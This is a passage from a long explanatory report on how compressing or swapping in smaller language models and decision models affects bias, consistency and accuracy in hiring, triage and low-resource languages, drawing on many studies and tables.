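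Rath and Maliakkal ran the most detailed recent study of pruning. They pruned Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5 mini at random, by magnitude and with Wanda. They asked each version ambiguous BBQ questions, repeating each question five times as in their quantization study. They conclude that Wanda is especially dangerous because it preserves fluent language while increasing bias. Their main example is Mistral with half of its weights removed. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by only 3.5%, but the share of stereotyped answers rose from 28.2% to 51.9%.

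This is a serious failure, but part of it could be guessing. A model that stopped answering "unknown" and chose between the two people at random would give stereotyped answers 50% of the time. Guessing alone cannot explain the higher rates for age (61.7%) and socioeconomic status (58.5%), which show a preference for stereotypes. The other two models hardly changed at the same level of pruning. Gemma's share of stereotyped answers stayed at 6.5% even though its perplexity rose by 46.5%, so perplexity was a poor guide to bias in both directions.

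At 70% pruning, all three models gave far more stereotyped answers. The table shows the effect of pruning with Wanda. The "opposite" shares are what remains after subtracting the stereotyped and "unknown" answers, and the net score is the stereotyped share minus the opposite share.

| | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B | Phi-3.5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped, original | 6.5% | 28.2% | 14.9% |
| Opposite, original | 0.6% | 11.3% | 5.3% |
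| Net score, original | 5.9 | 16.9 | 9.6 |
| Stereotyped, 70% pruned | 33.2% | 40.5% | 38.1% |
| Opposite, 70% pruned | 33.1% | 33.0% | 34.9% |
| Net score, 70% pruned | 0.1 | 7.5 | 3.2 |

Gemma could no longer do the task, and its answers split almost exactly three ways, as if it had picked at random. Its bias rose fivefold when measured by the share of stereotyped answers but disappeared when measured by the net score. Neither result is useful without knowing that the model had failed at the task.

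The study's headline counts need the same caution. Of 180 comparisons between original and pruned models, 141 showed a significant change, but a third of the comparisons involved random pruning, which destroyed the models' language ability at pruning levels of 30% or more. After 70% pruning with Wanda, models gave at least one stereotyped answer to 47–59% of the questions that had never received one before. This result is also compatible with guessing, because it falls between the 33% expected from one random guess repeated five times and the 87% expected from five independent random guesses per question.

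A 2025 workshop paper, *Does Compression Exacerbate Large Language Models' Social Bias?*, is one of the few recent studies to cover pruning, quantization and distillation together. It compared how well Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral models predicted pairs of sentences that differed only in which of about 600 demographic terms they contained. Compression strengthened stereotypes in some cases and had little effect in others, depending on the model.

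### Distilled reasoning models

Recent distillation often trains the small model to imitate text the large model has written, rather than to match its probabilities. DeepSeek, for example, made its small reasoning models by training existing Llama and Qwen models on worked answers from its large model, R1.

Marcuzzi and colleagues included two of these students in their study of quantization. Before quantization, the reasoning models were generally less stereotyped, less toxic and fairer than ordinary chat models from the same families. This comparison shows how reasoning training affects a model of a given size, but an organisation replacing R1 with one of its students would need to compare the student with R1.

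*Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (2025) compared reasoning models with their base versions and found that answers tended to be more biased when the reasoning was flawed. Distillation could therefore make bias worse if a student model copies the form of its teacher's reasoning but makes more mistakes in it, though the study did not test this directly.

### How to tell fairness from lost ability

Suppose two groups each contain 100 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants, and an employer replaces a reasonably good model with one that accepts people at random.

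| | Original model | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants accepted, group A | 90 | 50 |
| Qualified applicants accepted, group B | 80 | 50 |
| Unqualified applicants accepted, each group | 10 | 50 |
| Demographic parity difference | 5 points | 0 |
| Equalized odds difference | 10 points | 0 |

Both fairness measures improve to zero, but the number of qualified people rejected in group B rises from 20 to 50. If the replacement ignores the CV, changing the applicant's name has no systematic effect, so the replacement would also pass a counterfactual test.

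*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of AI products for screening CVs, found that some looked neutral only because they could not meaningfully distinguish between candidates. The audit calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality" and recommends measuring competence and bias separately.

*Beyond Bias Scores* (Manduru and Domeniconi, 2025) uses the term "vacuous neutrality" for the same problem in small language models. The study tested nine models with between 0.5 and about 4 billion parameters on BBQ questions. All nine had bias scores within about 15 points of zero on a scale from −100 to 100. The Qwen 2.5 models were among the most neutral, but they scored only about 16% on F1, a measure of accuracy that counts both missed and false answers. A model that always chose the same letter would score about 17% if F1 is averaged over the three letters, and the 3B Qwen model chose one position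 far too often. A badly formatted prompt could also cause this behaviour, but a user would be wrong to call the result fair either way.

Only two of the nine models, Phi-3.5 mini and Phi-4 mini, passed all four of the study's checks, for bias, accuracy, use of "unknown" and preference for answers in a particular position. Their results show that a small model can have both a low bias score and high accuracy.

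An organisation can apply similar checks to a replacement model. It should compare both models' scores on the test with what random guessing would score. On stereotype questions, it should count stereotyped, opposite and "unknown" answers separately, because stereotyped and opposite answers cancel out in a net score, which can stay low even as unjustified answers increase. It should also include questions whose text gives the answer, and repeat some questions with the options in a different order.

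For real decisions, the most informative comparison is within each group. If the replacement model ranks qualified members of group B above unqualified ones as reliably as the original did, a smaller gap between the groups is probably a real improvement. If the gap shrinks because the replacement ranks people poorly in both groups, the employer is paying less for decisions that are close to random.

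## Do smaller models decide less fairly in hiring and medicine?

A model's size is a poor guide to how fairly it treats applicants or patients. Studies of separately trained models have found large differences in bias, but the smaller models are not consistently worse. Models also differ in how much their decisions vary when nothing relevant has changed. In one audit of CV screening, rescoring the same CVs changed two OpenAI models' shortlists about as much as adding names did.

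### An audit of CV screening

Ul Haq and colleagues tested GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and the decision models Jev and Laya on 572 real CVs without names from 11 occupations. Each model scored every CV against one job description from the CV's occupation, so there were 11 pools of 41 to 65 applicants. The researchers then added one line to each CV that stated a gender, ethnicity or region of origin, or gave a name typical of one group.

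To measure the noise floor, they also ran the unchanged CVs through each model seven times.

| Variation between runs | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol | Jev | Laya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (out of 100) | 4.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rank in the pool | 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Changed fit-or-unfit labels | 5.6% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Changed places in the top five | 29.6% | 18.3% | 2.9% | 0% |

The first two rows are standard deviations. The last row compares the top five in each run with the five CVs that had the highest average scores over all seven runs. Of the 55 places on the 11 shortlists, a typical run changed about 16 for Luna, 10 for Sol and fewer than two for Jev.

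Jev's demographic effects were small but statistically significant. CVs with typically Black names scored 0.24 points higher than those with typically White names, and CVs with typically Asian names scored 0.11 points lower. CVs with women's names scored 0.16 points higher than those with men's names. The largest effect, 0.37 points, favoured CVs that stated an African origin over those that stated a North American one. Adding a line to the CVs removed at most 8.2% of the applicants on Jev's shortlists. That is about three more people across the 11 pools than running the model again would have removed.

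Neither OpenAI model showed a significant demographic effect on scores or ranks, but this does not mean that they are unbiased. The more a model's scores vary between runs, the larger a bias has to be before a study can detect it:

smallest detectable effect ≈ 1.96 × √2 × variation in score ÷ √(number of CVs)

The √2 is there because both scores in each comparison vary. With 572 CVs, the calculated threshold is about 0.06 points for Jev and 0.48 for Luna. The real thresholds are higher, because the added line also changes some CVs' scores more than others. Luna could therefore have a bias as large as Jev's largest, and this study would probably have missed it.

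Getting the same scores in every run doesn't guarantee stability either. Laya's scores never varied between runs, but adding almost any line to a CV, even "Gender: Male", moved the applicant down by about one or two places on average. These additions caused 12–24% of shortlisted applicants to lose their places.

### The source of the variation

Some of the difference between Jev and the OpenAI models comes from how they report their answers. The required-skills criterion is worth 30 of the 100 points and has five levels, so moving up one level adds 7.5 points. A generative model that is almost undecided between two neighbouring levels still has to pick one, so a tiny variation between runs can move the score by 7.5 points. A decision model averages the levels, weighted by their probabilities, so a shift from 52–48 to 48–52 moves the score by only 0.3 points.

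Choosing whole levels also produces more tied scores, which makes the last places on a shortlist less stable. The researchers could not lower the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, for the OpenAI models because these models accept only the default when reasoning is on.

Stable scores can still be wrong. On a second dataset, with 1,759 pairs of CVs and job descriptions labelled for suitability, Ul Haq and colleagues measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen suitable CV scores higher than a randomly chosen unsuitable one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Luna scored 0.647, Sol 0.636, Jev 0.632 and Laya 0.520. The first three were better than chance, but none was good enough to justify much confidence in the order of candidates ranked next to each other.

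Switching between models with nearly equal AUCs can still change which mistakes an employer makes. The researchers set each model's pass mark on separate data. At those marks, Sol rejected 54% of the suitable applicants and accepted 28% of the unsuitable ones, while Jev rejected about 43% of the suitable applicants and accepted 39% of the unsuitable ones. The study does not show whether these errors were more common for some demographic groups, because the researchers had removed demographic information from this dataset.

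### From a probability to a decision

Decision models, a new class of product, answer questions with a yes or no, a choice between options or a rating on a scale. TypeSafe AI released one called Jev in September 2026, and Perplexity, Cloudflare, IBM and Liquid AI have released open models that answer the same kinds of question. Every Jev customer uses the same weights, which TypeSafe does not adapt to hiring or any other application.

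*When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) tested Jev and five open decision models and found no bias measurements in the makers' documentation. The documentation for one of the models, Kev, warns against using it for consequential decisions about people without human review.

The main test used 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to prioritise a patient for a kidney transplant. Each had 135 versions that differed only in the person's age, race and gender. The table shows how gender changed the log-odds of a favourable answer, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the probability of a yes. If p starts at 50%, an increase of 0.10 in the log-odds raises it to 52.5%, and an increase of 0.21 to about 55%.

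| Model | Parameters | Women compared with men | Non-binary people compared with men |
|---|---|---|---|
| pplx-decider | 27B | +0.080 | +0.210 |
| clef-flash | 9B | +0.097 | +0.145 |
| granite-switch | 8B | +0.082 | +0.126 |
| Kev | 4B | +0.058 | +0.060 |
| d1 | 3B | +0.018 (not significant) | +0.024 (not significant) |
| Jev | undisclosed | +0.050 | +0.046 |

Among the open models, the advantage for non-binary people grows with size, and the smallest model, d1, has no significant gender effect. If smaller models were always less fair, the advantage would shrink with size. But the five models come from different makers, and d1 may be less affected by gender because it often misreads gender. When asked about the author of a child's sentence that stated the author's gender, d1 answered correctly only 58% of the time, compared with 81–100% for the other open models. It did much better on BBQ,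 the stereotype test, choosing the right person at least 90% of the time when the text contained the answer.

Age mattered more than gender in two of the models. With granite-switch, the log-odds of a favourable answer fell by about 0.32 between ages 20 and 100.

Turning probabilities into decisions can enlarge a small bias or hide it, depending on how many cases are close to the cut-off. Suppose a model gives every woman a 51% chance of being suitable and every man 49%. An employer who accepts everyone above 50% would accept every woman and reject every man, even though the gap is only 2 points. If nearly everyone scores below 20% or above 80%, the same gap changes hardly any decisions.

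The decision test was closer to the second case. Changing a man to a woman reversed 34 to 110 of the 3,150 answers (1–3.5%), depending on the model. Some of Jev's reversals were noise, since 1.4% of its answers changed when Havinga repeated identical requests. Amplification was much stronger in a test that asked whether a boy or a girl had written a sentence with no clue to the child's gender. Counting only those two options, clef-flash gave "girl" an average probability of 59%, but it chose "girl" in 89% of the cases where it picked one of them.

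Makers recommend acting only on confident answers. TypeSafe calculates confidence as:

confidence = (K × highest probability − 1) ÷ (K − 1)

Here K is the number of options. TypeSafe gives the example of a minimum confidence of 0.5, which requires a probability of at least 75% for a yes-or-no question. Nearly all the reversals in the decision test involved at least one answer below this level, so an organisation that sent such answers to a person would catch most of the reversals.

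The confidence rule worked less well on stereotypes. On ambiguous BBQ questions about gender, granite-switch named a person 347 times instead of answering "unknown", and 76% of these answers (about 264) matched the stereotype. The rule removed the answers the model was less confident about, which cut the stereotyped ones to about 180, but these made up 85% of the 212 answers that remained.

### Imitations of Jev

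A cheaper replacement may be a small model trained to imitate the original. AutoTrust AI offers two open models, JEV-9B and JEV-27B, which it describes as students of Jev 1.13 and as "indistinguishable" from it on AutoTrust's own test. AutoTrust bases this claim on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between a student's and a teacher's probabilities and is zero when they are identical. It reported a divergence of 0.028 for JEV-9B and 0.025 for JEV-27B. On Havinga's bias questions, the divergence was 3 to 9 times as large, at 0.17 to 0.25 for JEV-9B and 0.07 to 0.12 for JEV-27B.

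JEV-9B also had biases that Jev 1.13 lacked. It attributed 94% of the gender-neutral children's sentences to a girl, compared with 23% for Jev. It never answered "non-binary", which was Jev's most common answer. In this respect it resembled clef-flash, which was built from the same 9B Qwen model. On the ambiguous BBQ questions, Jev never named a person, while JEV-9B named one in 6% of cases, usually the stereotyped person.

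These results suggest that a student model can match its teacher on familiar questions but revert to its starting model's behavior on others. The two students were not given the yes-or-no decision test, so it is unclear how much the differences would affect decisions about people. AutoTrust advises against using JEV-9B for high-stakes decisions.

Even an update to the original model can change its answers. Between versions 1.13 and 1.14, Jev's share of "non-binary" answers fell from 66% to 47%. Customers who had asked for the latest version received 1.14 automatically.

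### Hiring models of different sizes

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models with 8 billion to more than 235 billion parameters in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, a study set in Singapore. For each of 100 jobs, they created 41 CVs with identical qualifications and no names. One was neutral, and the other 40 listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from one of four ethnic groups.

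The models scored each CV, and the researchers counted how often each group had at least one CV with the top score for the job. If a model ignored the irrelevant details, every group would reach the top score for every job. On average, groups reached it for only about 30% of jobs. The gap between the most and least successful groups averaged about 6 percentage points across the models. Chinese and Caucasian men generally did best, while Malay and Indian applicants tended to do worst.

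Tan and colleagues found no clear relationship between parameter count and bias. Two fairly small models, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral Small 3.2 24B, were among the closest to equal treatment when scoring CVs. When the models instead chose between two CVs, the best performers included the much larger Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick. The comparison is incomplete because makers do not disclose the sizes of several models. Paying for extra output did not reliably reduce bias either. When the models had to explain each score first, the average gap between groups rose from 6.3 to 7.2 points.

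Real applications allow a different test. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, compared general models with Match Score, a specialised model trained on hiring data, using about 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs. They work for Eightfold.ai, which makes Match Score, and the data came from the company. They counted a candidate as selected if the score was at or above the model's median, then calculated an impact ratio:

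impact ratio = lowest group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

A ratio of 1 means equal selection rates, and US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The table includes two pairs of general-purpose and "mini" OpenAI models, and two generations of Meta's Llama.

| | AUC | Impact ratio, race | Impact ratio, race and gender combined |
|---|---|---|---|
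| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.640 | 0.647 |
| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.786 | 0.714 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.74 | 0.667 | 0.666 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.76 | 0.689 | 0.673 |
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.957 | 0.906 |

One of the mini models had a better race ratio than both GPT models, and the other had a worse one. Llama 4 Maverick cost about a tenth as much to run as Llama 3.1 405B and was slightly more accurate and slightly fairer. Many of these differences are within the margin of error, which was about ±0.08 for Llama 3.1 405B's race ratio.

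The ratios are also not fully comparable, because a model that selects more people will tend to have a ratio closer to 1, and GPT-4o selected about 68% of candidates while Llama 4 Maverick selected about 54%. Unequal selection rates don't prove bias either, because the groups of real candidates may have differed in qualifications.

Match Score's advantage is large enough to suggest that training on the task can matter more than general ability, but independent researchers would need to confirm the result. The test counted a candidate as successful if an employer had interviewed them, made them an offer or hired them. If recruiters had seen Match Score's ratings when they made those choices, the test would overstate the model's accuracy.

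Models that search for candidates allow a clearer comparison of sizes. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the search ranks candidates by how close their numbers are to those of the job. Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, created pairs of freelancer profiles that differed only in masculine or feminine wording, then ranked each version among about 4,000 profiles. The table shows results for French. The overlap is the number of cases in which both versions reached the top ten, divided by the number in which at least one did.

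| Model | Parameters | Top-ten overlap | Average change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 small | 118M | 0% | 310 |
| E5 base | 278M | 20% | 525 |
| E5 large | 560M | 14% | 431 |
| Arctic Embed small | 33M | 75% | 127 |
| Arctic Embed medium | 109M | 62% | 162 |
| Arctic Embed large | 335M | 67% | 109 |

Model family mattered far more than size. The smallest Arctic model was much more stable than the largest E5 model, and about as good at finding suitable freelancers. All three E5 models strongly favoured the masculine version, while the two larger Arctic models did not consistently favour either. Jouanneau and colleagues, who work for the freelance platform Malt, caution that the Arctic models were trained mainly on English text, so they may be stable partly because they are barely sensitive to French grammar. In English, where the two versions differed by only a few pronouns, every model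 was stable.

Hiring studies also differ on who benefits. Jev and most of the other decision models slightly favoured women when a name or label revealed the applicant's gender. In the Singapore study, which used hobbies and languages instead, models gave men's CVs higher scores than women's in every ethnic group. This may be because developers train models not to discriminate based on obvious cues, and that training carries over poorly to subtle ones. The studies also used different models, groups and countries, so they do not settle the question.

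### Triage and clinical recommendations

Small models can match large ones at triage if they have learned from similar patients. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) compared methods for assigning emergency patients to one of five urgency levels. They fine-tuned (further trained) two 8B models on past triage decisions, and tested GPT-4o both with instructions alone and with 40 past cases chosen for their similarity to the new patient. BioBERT is an older and much smaller model for medical text.

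| Accuracy | Textbook cases | Korean hospital records | MIMIC hospital records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 78.7% | 52.0% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o with 40 similar cases | 82.0% | 71.8% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 58.4% | 64.9% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned | 68.9% | 62.9% | not tested |
| BioBERT, fine-tuned | not tested | 48.4% | 67.9% |

On both sets of hospital records, the fine-tuned 8B models were more accurate than GPT-4o with instructions alone, but GPT-4o did better than them when it also received similar cases. BioBERT matched this version of GPT-4o on the MIMIC records, where the researchers had 10,000 patients for training, but did worse on a measure that penalises larger mistakes more heavily. On the Korean records, BioBERT learned from only 689 patients at one hospital and did poorly on patients from another. A hospital that switches to a small specialised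 model may therefore see little drop in performance at first, but a larger one when its patients or procedures change.

Accuracy was modest overall, partly because the labels are imperfect. Those in MIMIC record nurses' initial judgements, which can be wrong.

Lee and colleagues also ran a counterfactual test on seven models. They made 12 versions of each of about 190 real patient records, changing only the patient's sex and race. The models' ratings differed by sex, and the difference was larger in some racial groups than in others. The researchers treated any change in rating as bias because the triage guidelines contain no explicit rules based on demographics, but they acknowledged that a patient's sex can sometimes be medically relevant.

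Bias in medical advice also appears in the combined results of many models. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 100 invented cases of patients with digestive complaints. Each case had a neutral version and 33 others that mentioned details such as race, income or housing. The models were more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for low-income, unemployed and homeless patients, and for some transgender patients.

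The odds that a model recommended a mental health assessment were 1.63 times as high for Black homeless patients as for the neutral version of the case. If a model recommended an assessment for 20% of neutral cases, it would recommend one for about 29% of Black homeless patients. Some of these patients might benefit, since poverty and homelessness can affect mental health. But doctors might take a digestive disease less seriously if the model suggests a psychological problem. Levartovsky and colleagues did not compare the ten models with one another, so their study cannot show whether cheaper ones were more biased.

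There is less evidence on decision models in medicine. Ul Haq and colleagues cite two studies that found little variation between runs, one of them on Jev's medical decisions. They also cite that study, along with one on legal documents, as evidence that decision models' answers can vary with the order of the options or the formatting of the text.

### What size predicts

A model's size is some guide to its ability but reveals very little about its bias. In triage, the 8B models needed training on local records to compete with GPT-4o, and they did worse on textbook cases. In hiring, a model's family, its training and the way it reports its answers often mattered more than its parameter count. Price was also a poor guide to consistency. Jev, the cheapest of the three models compared, varied least, but Luna varied more than the expensive Sol.

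Most of these studies compare models that differ in many ways besides size. They can show that some small models are as fair as large ones, but not how changing only a model's size would affect its fairness. The search models come closest to allowing that comparison, though their versions may also differ in training.

### The harm of arbitrary decisions

A decision is arbitrary when it depends on something that has no bearing on the case, such as which run of the model an applicant got. An applicant who loses an interview this way cannot regain it by becoming better qualified, and the employer cannot give an honest reason for the rejection. These harms occur even if arbitrary rejections are equally common in every group.

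When two equally good applicants compete for the last place on a shortlist, choosing between them at random may be as fair as any other method, and human recruiters are inconsistent too. This only partly justifies using Luna, whose ranks varied by 4.5 places in pools of about 50, because its noise also affects applicants who are not equally qualified. It hardly justifies such noise in triage, where a patient whose urgency the model underrates by chance may come to harm while waiting.

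Random variation can also burden groups unequally, since it mostly affects borderline cases and some groups have more of them.

A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can still be arbitrary. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) had Jev recommend a sentence for shoplifting, from 3 to 9 months. They began each case with an irrelevant roll of two dice. Changing the total from 2 to 12 raised the average sentence from 6.3 to 6.8 months, an increase of about 8% of the scale. In a separate test of car prices, the only significant difference between racial groups was $12.30, or 0.6% of the price range, so an audit limited to demographic cues would have missed the larger effect of the dice.

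Consistency can make an arbitrary decision worse when many employers use the same model. Suppose a noisy model gives an applicant a 20% chance of being shortlisted each time it scores their CV. If the applicant applies for ten similar jobs, the chance of being rejected every time is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A perfectly consistent model that rejects the applicant for one job will reject them for all ten.

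Different models can also tend to reject the same applicants. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten models with 14 to 35 billion parameters choose between pairs of applicants. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the models usually preferred the other applicant. If the models decided independently and each rejected half of the applicants, about 1% would be excluded. The base models, trained only to predict text, excluded 5.6%. After their makers trained them to follow instructions, the same models excluded 17.3%.

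Some of this agreement is desirable, because the further training made the models give more weight to qualifications, and a weak applicant may deserve to be rejected each time. But when Bone and colleagues varied applicants' ages and kept their qualifications the same, the trained models excluded 20.1% of applicants aged 45 to 58, compared with 14.5% of those aged 22 to 35. So after a rejection by one employer's model, an older applicant would gain less than a younger one from applying to an employer that uses a different model.

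## What happens to people who write in dialects or less common languages?

Compression usually harms performance more in languages with little training text than in English, especially below 4 bits or after heavy pruning. This makes a compressed model more likely to misread applications or descriptions of symptoms written in these languages. Text in these languages also costs more to process because models split it into more tokens, so a cheaper model saves the most on some of the languages it may handle worst. There is less evidence on dialects of English. Models often judge African American English harshly, but it is unclear whether smaller models do so more than large ones.

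### Scarce text and extra tokens

A model learns a language from its training data, and most languages have little text online. *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) reports that English makes up 42.6% of a recent web archive and Lithuanian 0.17%. Dialects can be just as rare. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) puts African American English at 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, and notes that developers' data-cleaning filters remove a disproportionate share of it. With so few examples, a model may learn rare word forms so weakly that compression disrupts them.

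Even uncompressed models do worse in these languages. Every model in the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) scored higher in English than it did on average in African languages.

Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, add to the problem. Developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary from sample text by merging characters that often occur together. Common English words become single tokens, while words in a rarely sampled language break into fragments. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) counted tokens in translations of the same sentences. With GPT-5's tokenizer, English needed 1.22 tokens per word. The 19 African languages in the study needed from 1.35 (Hausa) to 8.92 (Bambara in the N'Ko script) times as many, with a median of 1.88. Somide also cites a 2023 study by Petrov and colleagues that found some languages needed about 15 times as many tokens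 as others for the same text. In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) linked these differences to price, because speakers of such languages pay more for the same service when providers charge per token.

The table shows Somide's estimates of the annual cost of a chatbot that handles a million exchanges a month, each with 1,000 words in and 1,000 words out. Gemma 4 is an open-weight model from Google.

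| | GPT-5 | Gemma 4 | Saving from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | $182,700 | $20,100 | $162,600 |
| Yoruba | $338,700 | $41,600 | $297,100 |
| Amharic | $1,345,300 | $49,500 | $1,295,800 |
| Bambara (N'Ko script) | $1,629,700 | $175,000 | $1,454,700 |

Switching to Gemma 4 saves about eight times as much money in Amharic as in English. Gemma 4 costs less per token, and its tokenizer also handles the Amharic script much better. It uses 2.47 times as many tokens per word in Amharic as in English, compared with 7.36 times for the model it replaces.

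These estimates assume that a text has the same number of words in every language, so they overstate the cost of languages with long words. In the four models that Rasymas and Kvedaras tested, Lithuanian needed 2 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English, but only 1.7 to 2.1 times as many per sentence. Zulu, which builds long words from many parts, probably shows a similar difference. In CV screening, only the applicant's text costs more if the instructions and job description stay in English.

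The number of tokens a language needs per word is weak evidence of how well a model understands it. Across 15 African languages, Somide found almost no correlation (0.04) between tokens per word and GPT-4o's accuracy. Wolof needs only 1.52 times as many tokens per word as English, but GPT-4o averaged 37% on three tests in Wolof, compared with 59% in Amharic. *The Token Tax* (2025), which covered 10 models and 16 African languages, found lower accuracy where words split into more tokens, but the link was statistically significant in only about half of its comparisons. The amount of training text probably matters more.

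### Quantization across languages

*How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad study of quantized models in many languages. It covered four models with 8 to 103 billion parameters and up to 23 languages. Most benchmark scores fell only slightly. With the simpler of two 4-bit methods, the 103B model's scores fell by 0.7% in European languages and by 1.9% in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Scores fell more on harder tasks. On maths problems, 4-bit weights reduced a 35B model's score by 2.2% in English and by 13.1% on average in five other languages.

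Human ratings fell much more than automatic scores, but the two measure different things. With the better 4-bit method, the 103B model's automatic scores fell by 1.7% in Japanese and 0.3% in French, while its human ratings fell by 16.0% and 16.6%. The raters chose between an answer from the original model and one from the quantized model, so a fall of 16% means that they preferred the quantized model's answer 42% of the time instead of 50%. With 150 prompts per language, chance alone could almost produce that result. The human ratings also didn't show greater harm to languages with non-Latin scripts. French did about as badly as Japanese, and Korean did better than English.

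Later studies tested rarer languages and lower precision, where the differences are larger. In *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, Marie and Fujita (2025) tested translation between English and 55 other languages. They scored the translations with COMET, an automatic quality metric whose points are not strictly comparable between languages. At 2-bit precision, Qwen3 8B lost about 2 points when translating into Japanese or French and 17 into Bengali or Malayalam.

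Translation into English is more relevant to high-stakes decisions, because it depends on how well the model understands the original text. With one common 4-bit method, Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.3 points when translating from French, 7.7 from Bengali and 9.7 from Malayalam.

Choosing a smaller model can do more harm than quantizing a large one. The table shows COMET scores for three Qwen3 models translating from English.

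| | French | Japanese | Bengali | Malayalam | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, original | 81.7 | 87.1 | 80.0 | 65.4 | 54.9 |
| 32B, 4-bit AWQ | 81.6 | 86.5 | 79.6 | 64.7 | 54.4 |
| 8B, original | 80.8 | 85.7 | 76.1 | 57.9 | 42.0 |
| 1.7B, original | 74.2 | 80.4 | 50.1 | 35.9 | 27.3 |

The weights of the 4-bit 32B model and the 16-bit 8B model each take up about 16 gigabytes. The 32B model was better by less than a point in French and Japanese but by more than 12 points in Zulu, so a buyer who tested only in French would see little reason to prefer it.

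Measuring damage by the drop in accuracy points can hide harm in languages where a model was already weak. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, rounded the weights of Qwen 2.5 3B to 3 bits. The model's perplexity (lower is better) rose to 1.35 times its original level in English, 3.04 times in Japanese and 4.37 times in Arabic. But its accuracy on a four-option multiple-choice exam fell by about as many points in English (from 64.7% to 41.8%) as in Japanese (from 52.1% to 30.7%).

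Guessing would give 25%, so the Japanese score had less room to fall. The share of the model's advantage over guessing that survives is a better comparison:

share kept = (score after − 25) ÷ (score before − 25)

The model kept 42% of its advantage in English and only 21% in Japanese.

The pattern also varies between models. In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, Soualhi (2026) quantized four small models to 4 bits and tested them on an exam with ten options per question. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

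| | English | Russian | Arabic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | −4.9 | −6.7 | −0.7 | −5.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | −4.3 | −5.6 | −11.4 | −7.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | −5.4 | −16.1 | −7.5 | −9.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | +0.2 | +1.6 | −2.7 | −7.0 |

Quantization lowered scores more in Swahili than in English for all four models, while the results for Russian and Arabic depended on the model. Some of the original scores were too low to be informative. Qwen 3.5 4B scored 3.6% in Hindi before quantization, well below the 10% expected from guessing, which suggests it often failed to give a valid answer.

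### The language of the calibration text

The text sample that guides the rounding is usually in English. Soualhi's method uses no sample, so English samples cannot explain all of the harm to other languages.

When a model is quantized to 4 bits, the language of the calibration sample seems to matter little. Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (*Calibrating Beyond English*, 2026) quantized Llama 3.1 8B with AWQ and measured its perplexity in ten languages, including Swahili, Xhosa and Yoruba. Using a multilingual sample instead of an English one lowered average perplexity from 14.88 to 14.64. With GPTQ, a multilingual sample raised accuracy on an exam from 48.9% to 50.5%, a gain close to the margin of error. Marie and Fujita found that calibrating on Bengali changed translation scores by no more than 0.2 points at 4 bits, but helped at 2 bits.

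Large models may be even less sensitive to the language of the sample text used in quantization. Borgersen and Goodwin (2025), in *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, quantized Llama 3.3 70B using samples in English, Norwegian and Malayalam. Even at about 2 bits, the choice of sample made no significant difference to the model's accuracy in English or Norwegian. The paper's title is broader than the experiment supports, because the experiment tested whether the sample's language matters, not whether quantization harms rarer languages more. Norwegian is also fairly close to English, so the result may not hold for more distant languages.

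### Pruning across languages

The language of the sample matters far more in one kind of pruning. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a component called the router sends each token to a few of them. Such a model is cheap to run but takes up a lot of memory, so developers sometimes delete the experts that seem least important. The method that Rasymas and Kvedaras tested scores each expert on a sample of text:

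importance = average of (router's weight for the expert × size of the expert's output)

The average for each expert covers only the tokens that the router sends to it, and an expert that receives no tokens scores zero. If the sample is in English, the method can delete experts that the model needs to process another language.

In four models with 26 to 35 billion parameters, using English samples to remove a quarter of the experts lowered accuracy on a reading test by a median of 1.7 points in English and 21.4 in Lithuanian. In the worst case, Qwen3 30B kept 93.3% accuracy in English but fell from 89.9% to 22.3% in Lithuanian, which is no better than guessing.

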